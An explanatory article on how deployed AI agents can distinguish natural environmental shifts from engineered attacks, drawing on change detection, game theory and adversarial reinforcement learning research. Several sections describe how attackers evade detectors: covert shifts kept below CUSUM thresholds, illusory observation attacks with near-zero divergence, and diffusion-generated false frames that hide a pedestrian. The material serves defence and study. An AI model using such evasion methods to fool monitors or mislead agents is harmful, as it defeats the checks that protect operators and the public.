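# Chance or adversary: how a deployed agent can tell engineered changes in its environment from natural ones, and when its response should differ

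## The problem: a change may come from chance, an opponent or a helper

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Those surroundings change while the agent works, as when a sensor drifts, prices jump or a website's buttons move. Most changes have nothing to do with the agent, but some come from people who want it to fail or to serve them instead of its owner, and a few come from people who want to help it. Statisticians, game theorists, control engineers, fraud investigators and security researchers have developed methods relevant to telling these causes apart. Their work is also relevant to whether an agent needs to do so, since the best response is sometimes the same whatever the cause.

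### A notice of new bank details

In an invented case, a manufacturer uses an agent to check suppliers' invoices against its orders and pay them. One supplier, a maker of bearings, has used the same bank account for six years. Then an email arrives in the supplier's name. The writer says the firm has changed banks, gives a new account number, and asks for this month's £48,000 to go there.

Firms do change banks, but criminals also send emails of this kind, often from an address very like the supplier's and with a fake invoice attached, according to Report Fraud's *Mandate fraud*, a page of advice from the British police. The crime is known as mandate fraud or business email compromise, among other names. IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, puts losses from it in 2025 at $3 billion, more than for any other type of crime on its list except investment fraud.

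The email raises two questions: what caused the change, and what the agent should do about it. The agent can follow the police advice on the second without answering the first. Report Fraud tells businesses to contact the supplier through official contact details before paying into a new account and, for large sums, to send a small test payment and confirm that it has arrived. A phone call costs little compared with £48,000, and it is equally sensible whether an honest supplier or a thief wrote the email.

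The Police Service of Northern Ireland's *Mandate fraud* argues that firms seldom change bank accounts, so any request to update the records deserves suspicion. But the argument also depends on how common forged notices are. They may be even rarer than genuine changes, in which case most notices would be honest. Some changes also can't be checked with a phone call. When there is no easy way to check, the agent has to act on its best guess about the cause or choose an action that works tolerably well whatever the cause.

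The payment agent is one of many kinds of agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the consequences, repeating this until it reaches its goal or exhausts its budget. A simple example is a learned controller, such as a program that has found by trial and error how far to open a valve at each temperature. Newer agents are large language models with tools, which are software that lets the model search a database, operate a web browser or send a payment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used products of this kind. Agents are already used for purchasing. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) gives the example of the manufacturer Toro, where an AI system analyses tariffs, commodity prices and economic signals and recommends purchases, which the human operator only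 has to accept.

The harm from a wrong guess depends on more than the model's skill. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model together with a control loop, an interface and a set of permissions, and notes that a weak model can hold broad credentials. A payment agent that may only draft transfers can do less damage when someone fools it than one that may also send them. Language models also add a weakness, prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the model's input to make the model follow it as an instruction.

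### Wiener's two devils

The study of automatic control has long been concerned with the difference between chance and an opponent. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950), who had worked on prediction for anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, described it in theological terms in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He pictured the scientist as a player in a game against disorder and asked what kind of devil the scientist was playing against. The Manichaeans, followers of an ancient religion, saw good and evil as two opposing armies, while Saint Augustine saw evil as only the absence of good.

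Wiener's Manichaean devil is an opponent who means to win and will use any trick to do it, including bluffing. He keeps his methods secret and changes them as soon as he sees that someone is beginning to understand them. The Augustinian devil is disorder without intent. Understanding it may take all the resources a scientist has, but "when we have uncovered it, we have in a certain sense exorcised it", because it will not change to confuse the scientist again.

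The manufacturer could face both devils. A faulty import routine that swaps two digits in account numbers is Augustinian, because the problem ends once an engineer finds and repairs the fault. A fraudster whose emails the agent catches by their misspelt addresses is Manichaean, because he will register a better address. Wiener argued that the two call for different tactics. A physicist can fail for years and succeed once, so is governed by their best moments, whereas a chess player is "governed more by his worst moments" because his opponent is waiting for a single mistake.

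Wiener advised scientists against assuming the Manichaean devil everywhere, even though a defence good enough for an enemy should also withstand an accident. They would waste effort on tricks that nobody was playing, which he compared to "shadow-boxing with ghosts". But the trusting habit also has a drawback, because it tends to make scientists the dupes of unprincipled people in war and politics. Wiener's advice to be naive was meant for physicists, and it rested on their experience that nature had never changed its behaviour to frustrate them. People who run a company's inbox have no comparable experience to justify the same trust.

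One of Wiener's examples fits neither devil well. Just when medicine seems to have conquered a germ, the germ may mutate and put doctors back where they started. A change can result from an agent's actions, undo their effects, and look designed, even though nobody intended it.

### Terms

A natural shift is a change in the agent's environment or inputs that nobody made in order to affect the agent, such as a warehouse scale that begins to read two per cent heavy, or the resistant germ. An engineered shift is a change that someone made in order to influence what the agent does, such as the forged email. Helpers also engineer shifts, as when a supplier rearranges its invoices so that the agent can read them more easily. An adversary is whoever makes an engineered shift against the interests of the agent or its user, such as the fraudster in the bank-details case.

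The supplier's genuine notice is a borderline case. The supplier sends it to make the agent pay a different account, but the notice only reports a move that the supplier made for its own reasons. It therefore makes sense to count the move and the notice together as a natural shift.

A threat model states what the adversary wants, knows and can change. A threat model for the payment agent might state that the adversary wants to divert one payment, knows the supplier's name and usual invoice date, and can send email but cannot alter the manufacturer's records. The phone call is a useful check only if those records are intact, because an adversary who has already replaced the supplier's number in them will answer the phone and confirm the new account. Security researchers use the term adaptive attacker for an adversary who knows the defence in use and designs the attack to pass it, a concept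 close to Wiener's Manichaean devil.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of acting over time, made up of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another). For the payment agent, a state could be the invoices due and the accounts on file, the actions could be to pay, wait or phone, and the rewards could count money saved and lost. A natural shift changes the probabilities or the rewards. For example, the supplier's office might start answering only half of its calls. An adversary is harder to fit into the model because the outcome now also depends on someone else's choices. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) therefore adds to the MDP a set of actions the adversary can take and the agent's beliefs about which of them the adversary will take in each state.

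KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and so how easily they can be told apart from data. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)). This is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one observation from P gives for P over Q. Suppose that 10 per cent of genuine notices and 60 per cent of forged ones ask for payment the same day. The divergence of the forged from the genuine is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. If a run of notices all came from one forger, four of them would on average carry enough evidence to shift the odds about twentyfold towards forgery, since 4 × 0.75 = 3 and e³ is about 20. If the forger asks for same-day payment only 15 per cent of the time, the divergence falls to about 0.012, and the same shift takes about 245 notices. At 10 per cent the divergence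 is zero, and this feature alone cannot distinguish forged notices from genuine ones, however many the agent sees.

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of natural cases that it flags as attacks. If 400 suppliers really change banks and the detector flags eight of their notices, the rate is 2 per cent. This rate does not measure what share of the alarms are false.

### Three rooms and two boxes

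In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) built a set of test worlds for agents that learn from reward. Each world is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. In the "friend or foe" world, the agent starts each episode in one of three rooms. Each room has two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In the green room a friend has chosen which box holds the reward, in the red room a foe has chosen, and in the white room the choice is random.

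Friend and foe are both short programs that predict the agent's next choice from its past ones. The friend puts the reward in the box the agent seems most likely to open, and the foe puts it in the box the agent seems least likely to open. Both use a smoothed form of fictitious play, a method from game theory in which a player expects the other side to choose each option as often as it has so far. Gallego and colleagues, who later built their own version of the world, write the prediction rule as p ← αp + (1 − α)a. Here p holds the estimated probabilities of the two boxes, and a is 1 for the box the agent has just opened and 0 for the other. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher α makes the estimate change more slowly. With α at 0.9 and an even start, one visit to box 1 raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.55, and a second visit raises it to 0.595.

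The best strategy differs between the rooms. In the white room, the agent should learn which box is more likely to hold the reward, if either is, and keep choosing it. In the green room, it should pick either box and stick to it, so that the friend can predict its choice. Sticking to one box does badly in the red room, where Leike and colleagues say that the agent must randomise. If it chooses by flipping a fair coin, it will find the reward half the time, whatever the foe predicts.

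Under this rule, an agent with a memory could do better than the coin. From an even start, each visit to a box raises the foe's estimate for that box above one half, so the foe puts the next reward in the other box. An agent that alternates will then collect the reward every time. A human opponent would notice the pattern after a few rounds. By Wiener's standard this foe is only half Manichaean, because it works against the agent but never changes its policy after the agent has learned it. Randomising is still safer because it requires no knowledge of how the foe predicts.

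Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow and A2C, two learning algorithms that were recent at the time. Rainbow estimates the value of each action and takes the best one, except when it moves at random to explore. A2C learns a probability for each action. The team trained each algorithm for a million steps from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, which makes both algorithms' results look somewhat better. In the friend's room, both reached the best behaviour in most runs. Rainbow also did well in most runs in the white room.

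Rainbow and A2C performed differently in the foe's room. Rainbow learned to walk up into a wall and keep bumping against it until a random exploratory move carried it left or right, which made its choice random. This worked reasonably well while random moves were common, but the training schedule cut them to one in a hundred, and by the end the agent was almost predictable and did poorly. A2C learned a random policy and came close to the best score a fixed policy could achieve in all three rooms. Fixed policies were the benchmark because the agents had no memory and could not see the foe's record of their past choices.

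A2C succeeded without having to work out who had placed the reward. For ease of evaluation, the team trained the agents separately in each room, and an agent in the foe's room learned that mixing its choices earned more reward. The team required only one algorithm that could learn to do well in each room, which is easier than training one agent that can enter an unmarked room and infer what kind it is. The team tested natural shift in a separate world in the same collection, where a bridge across a lake of lava moved by one cell after training. Reaching the goal there earned 50 points minus one for each step, but both algorithms failed badly, with Rainbow averaging −72.5 and A2C −78.5. No agent had to decide whether a change was natural, like the bridge's move, or made by a foe.

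The experiment is best read as an early statement of the question. Two members of the team, Ortega and Legg, later defined friendly and adversarial behaviour in *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018) by how an environment reacts to the agent's private strategy. Gallego and colleagues studied how the agent should respond, comparing learners that made different assumptions about the opponent. They used a version of the foe's room without the grid, where a right choice scored 50 and a wrong one scored −50. Ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and does not model an opponent, lost to the foe. A learner that tracked roughly the foe's last five moves broke even. A learner that modelled the foe as another learner came out ahead, although its model did not describe the foe exactly. It also came out ahead when the grid was restored.

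So an agent gains from modelling an opponent that exists. But the two successful learners knew from the start that they had an opponent, and the method assumes that the agent sees each of the opponent's moves afterwards. The payment agent has neither advantage when the email about the bearings supplier arrives, so it must first find out whether there is an opponent.

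## Detecting that something has changed, and attacks designed to go unnoticed

An agent has to notice a change before it can ask who made it. Statisticians call this task sequential change detection, which means watching a stream of observations and raising an alarm soon after their distribution changes, with few false alarms.

Suppose the payment agent also checks deliveries of steel rod, which the manufacturer buys by weight. For each delivery, the agent subtracts the weight on the manufacturer's scale from the weight on the invoice. The difference normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Then the average rises to 0.5 kg, so the manufacturer is paying for an average of half a kilogram more per delivery than its scale registers.

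### Adding up the evidence

The basic tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under another. Here the hypotheses are that the average gap is now 0.5 kg and that it is still zero. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 kg, the ratio for a gap of x kg is e^(0.5x − 0.125). A delivery that is 1.5 kg short is about 1.9 times as probable if the average is now 0.5 kg. A likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when the ratio passes a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false alarm rate misses fewer real changes.

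One delivery is weak evidence, so the agent needs a way to combine many. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the main methods. The Shewhart chart, a standard tool of factory quality control, tests each observation separately. It ignores everything that came before, which makes it slow to catch a small but lasting shift. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running score instead:

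S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t)))

Here x_t is the newest observation, and p₀ and p₁ are the probability densities before and after the change. The score starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold b. For the steel, each delivery adds 0.5x − 0.125. If the first four gaps are 1.0, −0.3, −0.9 and 1.2 kg, the score rises to 0.375, falls to 0.1, drops to zero and then climbs to 0.475. Without the floor at zero, the score would be about −125 after a thousand ordinary deliveries, and after a real shift it would have to climb all the way back before it could reach b.

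A delivery adds an average of −0.125 to the score before the change, which keeps the score near zero, and +0.125 after it, which makes the score climb. The +0.125 is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. For a normal distribution whose average moves, the divergence is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, or 0.5²/2 = 0.125.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), with a threshold of b, the average time to a false alarm grows like e^b, while the delay in catching a real change is about b divided by the KL divergence. If the manufacturer accepts about one false alarm in 10,000 deliveries, b is ln(10,000), or 9.2, and the delay is roughly 9.2/0.125, or 74 deliveries. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 18 deliveries to the delay. CUSUM is attractive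 because this added delay is small and because it has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms when the observations are independent and the detector knows both distributions.

The rule becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. A fuller approximation puts the average time to a false alarm at (e^b − b − 1)/D and the average delay at (b + e^(−b) − 1)/D, where b is the threshold and D is the divergence. For the steel, it gives a delay of about 49 deliveries, because a threshold of 7.1 is high enough to keep false alarms as rare as required.

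Small shifts are much harder to catch. Xie and colleagues simulated a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see in a plot of the data. The change came at observation 500, and CUSUM with a threshold of 2 caught it 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have reacted faster but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

### An alarm reports a change, not its cause

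In change detection, an alarm is false only if nothing has changed. The alarm about the steel could be correct in this sense and still leave open the agent's main question, which is whether the change is natural or engineered. The scale may have begun to read light, which would be a natural shift, or the supplier may have begun to send half a kilogram less than it bills for, hoping the agent will pay anyway. Both causes would produce the same numbers and the same CUSUM score.

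Research on learning agents sometimes treats a detected change as an attack. In *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2024) collect an agent's transitions (the state, the action, the next state and the reward) while nobody is attacking it, and sort them into clusters. Their detector then looks for later transitions that lie unusually far from the clusters. Formally, it chooses between the hypothesis that the environment still follows its old model and the hypothesis that it follows a new one, which they label "attack". The label suits their experiments, which subject four small learning tasks to four kinds of attack, but in a warehouse a worn part could set off the same alarm.

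Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, look for a similar signal, which they call drift. They write the states an agent passes through as a string, then count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a recent string into an older one. A large count suggests that the environment's transition probabilities have changed. They do not consider attackers, but an attacker who altered the agent's observations could raise the count, as could a worn part.

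A detector can instead look for marks that only a deliberate attack would leave. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, tried this with agents that play Atari games from the screen image. An attacker who alters the image slightly usually searches nearby images for one that pushes the agent's neural network towards a wrong action. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen reasoned that the network's loss (here, a measure of uncertainty about its preferred action) should curve differently around an image found this way than around an ordinary one. Their detector changes the image slightly, predicts from the slope how the loss should change, and flags the image if the prediction is off by an unusual amount. They tested it against six attack methods and report that it still worked against attacks they designed specifically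 to evade it.

This is evidence about cause, but only about attacks that involve searching for a tiny change to the image. It doesn't help when the attacker parks a van in front of a camera, or is a supplier who sends too little steel. In those cases the agent can only notice that something has changed, and the attacker can try to prevent even that.

### Staying below the threshold

An attacker can delay detection by making the shift smaller, because the size of the shift is in the denominator of the delay formula. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows how rarely CUSUM is set to raise false alarms and chooses the size of the shift accordingly. If the shift stays fixed, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Their attacker makes the delay grow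 in direct proportion to that time. If the defender makes false alarms ten times rarer, an attacker who shrinks the shift to match will go unnoticed for about ten times as long.

To do this, the attacker has to shrink the KL divergence in inverse proportion to the time between false alarms. The simple formula is not accurate for shifts this small. For a shortfall of 0.01 kg, it gives a delay of 184,000 deliveries, which is impossible for a detector that raises a false alarm every 10,000 deliveries. Ramtin and colleagues prove that the standard fuller approximations become exact as the shift shrinks in this way. The table applies them to a supplier who sends too little steel, at the same false alarm rate.

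| Shortfall per delivery | KL divergence | Average delay before the alarm | Total shortfall by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 0.125 | 49 deliveries | 25 kg |
| 0.1 kg | 0.005 | 605 deliveries | 60 kg |
| 0.03 kg | 0.00045 | 2,560 deliveries | 77 kg |
| 0.01 kg | 0.00005 | 5,640 deliveries | 56 kg |

A supplier who shorts each delivery by 0.03 kg gains three times as much steel in total as one who shorts each by 0.5 kg, but needs over fifty times as many deliveries. Below 0.03 kg, the extra deliveries no longer make up for the smaller amounts. At 0.01 kg, an alarm is weak evidence of a shortfall, because false alarms are almost as frequent as real ones.

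The result would be different if harm grew faster with the size of the shift. Ramtin and colleagues model total damage as the delay multiplied by an increasing function of the KL divergence. For the steel, that function is a square root, because the loss per delivery is proportional to the shortfall. If harm were proportional to the divergence itself, the smallest shortfall in the table would do less than a twentieth of the damage of the largest. An example might be a machine that tolerates small errors in a valve setting but breaks under large ones. Unlike a company that pays invoices, such a system is protected against an attacker who hides by making small changes.

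The table's figures are also too favorable to the defender, because they are for a CUSUM tuned to the exact shortfall the supplier has chosen, which a real defender would have to guess.

Instead of using a fixed threshold, a defender can choose its alarm rule by anticipating how the attacker will respond. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) treats detection as a game between two players. The attacker falsifies the travel times that vehicles use to choose their routes. The defender sees the same falsified times and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. Its score falls with the number of vehicles still on the road and with each false alarm, so the harm from missed attacks and false alarms is measured on one scale. In training, each player repeatedly learns its best response to the other's current mix of strategies.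 The defender ends up with a mix of alarm rules, so the attacker has no single threshold to stay under. But the defender trains only against the kind of attacker in the model, and a real attacker may have different goals or be able to change other things.

### Attacks that look like normal operation

A small shift is only one way to hide. An attacker can also make large changes, as long as the result looks like something the agent often sees. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, consider an attacker who sits between the environment and the agent's sensors and can replace every observation. The attacker tries to make the agent's total reward as low as possible, subject to one constraint:

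KL(ρ₀ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

Here ρ₀ is the probability distribution over whole sequences of observations and actions when nobody interferes, ρ_ν is the corresponding distribution under attack ν, and ε is a small number the attacker chooses. Earlier work mostly limited how far each observation could move from the truth, whereas this constraint limits how much evidence the agent can gather.

If ε is zero, the two distributions are identical, so every sequence is as probable under attack as without one. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore always zero, and the agent gains no evidence however long it watches. A different test would not help, because any rule for raising alarms would raise them equally often with or without an attack.

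When ε is small but not zero, the same theory limits how often a detector can catch an attack. For example, if a detector has a false alarm rate of 3 per cent and an attack has a divergence of 0.01 over an episode, the detector can catch at most about 6 per cent of attacked episodes. The divergence adds up over independent episodes, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden through a hundred of them must keep closer to normal in each.

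Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step environment to illustrate what an attacker gives up by staying hidden. The environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent sees the state and chooses between two actions, and its reward depends on both. Without an attack, it earns 1 on average. An attacker who does not mind detection always shows the wrong state, and the agent earns 0. But the agent now sees the less likely state two thirds of the time, which makes the attack detectable. The divergence between the attacked and normal observations is (1/3) × ln 2, or about 0.23 per round, so about 13 rounds would on average shift the odds twentyfold towards an attack.

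To be undetectable, the attacker has to show each state as often as it normally appears. When the true state is the rare one, the attacker always shows the common one. When the true state is the common one, it shows the rare one half the time. The common state occurs in 2/3 of rounds, so the agent sees the rare state in 1/3 of rounds, which is its normal frequency. The agent still chooses correctly in the 1/3 of rounds when it is truthfully shown the common state, and it earns 1/6 on average. These three averages fit a reward of 2 for a correct choice in the rare state, 1/2 for a correct choice in the common state, and nothing for a mistake.

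Staying hidden therefore reduces the damage this attacker can do by a sixth. The reduction is larger when the environment is more predictable. If the two states were equally likely, there would be no reduction, because the attacker could swap them every time without being detected. If one state came up 99 times in 100, an undetectable attacker could mislead the agent in only 2 rounds out of 100.

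The example also depends on the agent not seeing its rewards. An agent that learned its earnings after each round would soon notice them fall from 1 to 1/6. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent has no trustworthy reward signal after deployment, and note that in many settings rewards are rare or arrive late. The payment agent is between these two cases, because it will find out that it has paid a thief, but perhaps not until the real supplier complains a month later.

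The team then tested the idea on four standard simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum), making a simple robot hop (Hopper), and making another run (HalfCheetah). Their undetectable attack starts by showing the agent a false but plausible first observation. It then simulates what would have followed from that observation, given the agent's own actions, so the agent sees a perfectly consistent run of the task that differs from the real one. The team also trained attacks that were allowed to diverge slightly from normal.

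For the defence, they combined a recent anomaly detector with a CUSUM rule and set the false-alarm rate to 3 per cent. This caught two established types of attack almost every time but rarely caught the attacks with a small permitted divergence. Without a detector, the established attacks did more damage. But when the team counted only the damage in episodes that the detector missed, the established attacks scored nearly zero, and the hidden attacks did the most harm on average. Making the agent more robust was not a good substitute for detection. One such method, which averages the agent's decisions over randomly altered observations, improved performance by 61 per cent on average under small attacks but only 15 per cent under large ones.

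People did no better than the software. Ten participants watched a normal video of CartPole and Pendulum, then judged whether further videos showed the same system. They recognised the established attacks accurately, but accepted videos of the hidden attacks almost as often as they accepted normal videos. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The participants also did not know they were looking for an attack, and engineers who knew the machine might have done better.

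### Knowing the environment better than the attacker does

These attacks need a good model of the environment. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their attacker access to the rules by which the environment moves from state to state, but a real attacker may have to learn them. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an attacker who watches a system in operation, then takes control of it and feeds the agent invented readings. The agent has no explicit model of the system either, and has only learned, by trial and error, how much reward to expect from each action in each state.

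Those expectations are enough for a test. In a Markov decision process, the value Q(x, u) of taking action u in state x should equal, on average, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation. After each step, the agent can calculate how far its experience departs from it:

d = Q(x, u) − r − γV(x′)

Here r is the reward, x′ is the next state, V(x′) is the value of the best action there, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A single deviation may be large by chance, so the agent averages the deviations for each combination of state and action, discards combinations it has seen too rarely, and looks at the largest remaining average.

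Let ε now stand for the largest error in the agent's learned values. If nobody is interfering, each average eventually settles within (1 + γ)ε of zero, because Q(x, u) can be wrong by ε and the discounted value of the next state by another γε. The agent raises an alarm if any average lies beyond that limit. Under attack, the invented readings follow the attacker's model instead of the real system, and the attacker's mistakes push the averages away from zero. Φ_min is the smallest such push over all states and actions. The agent's own errors can hide up to (1 + γ)ε of it. The alarm is therefore guaranteed to tell the two situations apart only if

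Φ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε

With a discount factor of 0.4 and a largest error of 0.1, the alarm limit is 0.14, and the attacker's mistakes must be worth more than 0.28 everywhere. Φ_min measures how wrong the attacker is about the environment, and ε measures how wrong the agent is. In effect, the agent must know its environment better than the attacker does, which Rani and Franceschetti call an information advantage.

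They checked the result on a small random walk, in which an agent on a line of eleven positions earns most at the centre but often doesn't move the way it intends. After the agent had trained for 5,000 steps and the attacker had watched for 1,000, the test detected the attack and raised no alarm when there was none. They then ran 1,000 trials for each of many combinations of the two learning times. As their theory predicts, a straight line separated the combinations where the agent usually detected the attack from those where it usually failed. If the attacker watches for twice as long, the agent must train for about twice as long to detect the attack. The required ratio of training time to watching time can be large, because it contains the factor (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.4 and about 3,600 at 0.9. An agent that gives more weight to distant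 rewards may therefore need to train for much longer than the attacker watches.

Attacking only some of the time helps the attacker here too. If the attacker interferes in a fraction ν of steps, the condition for guaranteed detection becomes νΦ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε. An attacker who interferes in one step out of ten can therefore escape an agent whose values are up to ten times more accurate than guaranteed detection of a constant attack requires, but controls the system only a tenth of the time.

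The guarantees hold only in the long run, and an attacker may need just a few minutes to wreck a machine. The test also does not identify what caused a change. If a motor wears out, the agent's learned values will no longer match its experience, and the averages may leave the safe range just as they would under attack. Rani and Franceschetti leave detecting natural drift to future work. If the attacker's model is perfect, Φ_min is zero and the test fails. The agent would then need something the attacker cannot predict, such as secret random signals added to its own actions.

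### False pictures that two standard detectors missed

Matching a whole probability distribution is harder when the agent sees through a camera, because an image has thousands of pixels. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* with a diffusion model, which produces realistic images by removing noise step by step. They train it to generate the next frame from the preceding ones. During the attack, they steer it towards frames that lead the agent to a bad action, and use a second network to keep the frames realistic.

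The attack comes in two versions. In a driving example, a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is walking. One version removes only the pedestrian from what the car sees. The other shows the car an imagined journey in which it has already passed the crossing. Either way, the car drives on and hits the pedestrian. The attacker needs a lot of access, including the true camera images in real time, the agent's policy and full knowledge of its defences. Producing each false frame takes about a fifth of a second.

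The attack worked against every defence tested. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, an undisturbed agent scored 34.1. When the agent used a diffusion model to clean up its observations as a defence, the strongest earlier attack lowered its score to 26.8. Removing or adding objects lowered it to 21.8, and imagined journeys lowered it to 10.6.

Sun and colleagues also ran two standard detectors on Freeway. One was CUSUM, and the other flagged frames that departed too far from the median for three steps in a row. Neither detected either version of the attack, but they also missed much cruder attacks, including one that rotated the picture by one degree. Both detectors tracked only the distance between one frame and the next, so an attack that keeps this distance normal will pass whatever else it changes. The test is therefore weaker evidence than the argument from zero divergence.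 Two simple detectors failed in one game, and a detector that tracked the cars and the player might have succeeded. But a more specialised tool also failed. It recognised about 95 per cent of ordinary diffusion-generated images from Freeway but less than 5 per cent of those from the attack.

The attack has its own weaknesses. If a pedestrian vanishes between two frames, an agent that knows people do not vanish could notice the break. The imagined journey is continuous, but it drifts further from reality with every frame. Sun and colleagues point out that a single true observation before the crash would expose it. This suggests that an agent could defend itself by getting one observation by a route the attacker does not control, such as the phone call about the supplier's new bank details, rather than by watching the same camera more closely.

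## Probing the environment to see whether it reacts

The detectors described so far mostly rely on passive observation. An agent can also change its own behaviour and see whether the environment changes in response. For example, a worn scale will under-read the weight of steel deliveries whatever the agent does, but a supplier who sends too little steel may stop when cheating is no longer profitable.

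### Attitude as a reaction to the agent's strategy

Ortega and Legg define friendly and adversarial behaviour by this kind of reaction. In their model, the environment may have learned something about the agent's private strategy, either from experience or by spying. The strategy is the set of probabilities with which the agent will choose its actions. An adversarial environment uses this information to lower the agent's payoff, and a friendly one uses it to raise the payoff. An indifferent environment behaves the same way whatever the strategy.

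The model is a game of one round. The agent chooses an action X, the environment chooses Z, and the agent receives a payoff U(X, Z). Each side starts with a habitual strategy, Q, and may move to a new one, P. Both choices affect a single quantity:

J = E[U(X, Z)] − (1/α) KL(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) − (1/β) KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

The first term is the agent's average payoff. The two KL divergences measure how far each side has moved from its habit, and α and β set the penalty for that movement. The agent tries to make J large. If α is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the agent keeps to its habit, and if α is large, the agent can respond almost freely.

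A positive β for the environment describes a friend, who also tries to make J large, and a negative β describes a foe, who tries to make J small. (The last term is then positive, so moving away from habit raises J, which works against the foe.) The absolute value of β determines how far the environment can move from its habit. When β is zero, the environment keeps to its habit whatever the agent does, as a random environment would.

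For any given strategy of the agent, the environment's best response is

P(z) ∝ Q(z) × e^(βU(z))

Here U(z) is the agent's average payoff if the environment chooses z, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. The environment shifts its habitual probabilities towards options that are good for the agent if β is positive, or bad for the agent if β is negative.

### Four two-armed bandits

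Ortega and Legg illustrate the model with bandits, which are repeated choices between options, called arms, with uncertain rewards. Each of their four bandits has two arms and hides a reward of 1 behind one of them in every round. All four have the same habit of choosing arm 1 with probability 0.4 and arm 2 with probability 0.6. The set-up resembles the friend-or-foe rooms, except that the attitude can take any value between friend and foe.

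An agent that flips a fair coin earns 0.5 per round on average from every bandit, wherever the bandit puts the reward. The factor e^(βU(z)) is therefore the same for both arms and cancels in the rescaling. This leaves the bandit's habitual probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 unchanged, and the agent earns 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5.

Suppose the agent always pulls arm 1, and β is −1. The bandit multiplies 0.4 by e^(−1), which gives 0.147, and leaves the 0.6 for arm 2 unchanged. The reward is therefore behind arm 1 with probability 0.147/0.747, or about 0.20. If the agent always pulls arm 2, the same calculation puts the reward behind arm 2 with probability 0.36. The predictable agent in the example plays arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500, so it averages 0.28.

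| Bandit | β | Coin flips | Always arm 1 | Always arm 2 | Each arm for half the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The coin-flipping agent and the predictable agent both pull each arm about half the time, so a gap between their total rewards cannot come from one arm being better. The gap shows that the bandit is reacting to the agent's strategy, and its direction shows whether the bandit is helping or hindering the agent.

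An agent that chooses by coin flip is safe from all four bandits, but it never learns which one it faces. To find out, it has to play predictably and accept some losses. With β at −1, an agent that already knows the bandit's habit needs about 28 predictable rounds on average to shift the odds twentyfold towards an adversary. Over those rounds it earns about 6 fewer rewards than it would by flipping a coin. With β at −0.1, it loses only 0.024 rewards per round, but it needs about 2,500 rounds and loses about 60 rewards in total. The agent therefore loses more rewards identifying a weak opponent than a strong one, although the weak opponent does less harm per round.

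Ortega and Legg also suggest a test based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The agent checks whether knowing its strategy as well as its action helps to predict the environment's choice. In rounds where the agent pulls arm 1, if β is zero, the reward is there 40 per cent of the time, whether the agent chose the arm by plan or by coin flip. If β is −1, the reward is there 40 per cent of the time after a coin flip but only 20 per cent when the agent had planned to pull that arm. The action is the same in both cases, so the bandit must have had some information about the plan.

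The attitude also affects what the agent should do. In another experiment, Ortega and Legg used a four-armed bandit in which the arm with the highest average payoff also had the least variable payoffs. When β was near zero, the agent did best by pulling that arm almost every time. Against a hostile bandit, it had to mix its choices. With a friendly one, it did best by choosing an arm with more variable payoffs, because a friendly bandit can improve those more easily.

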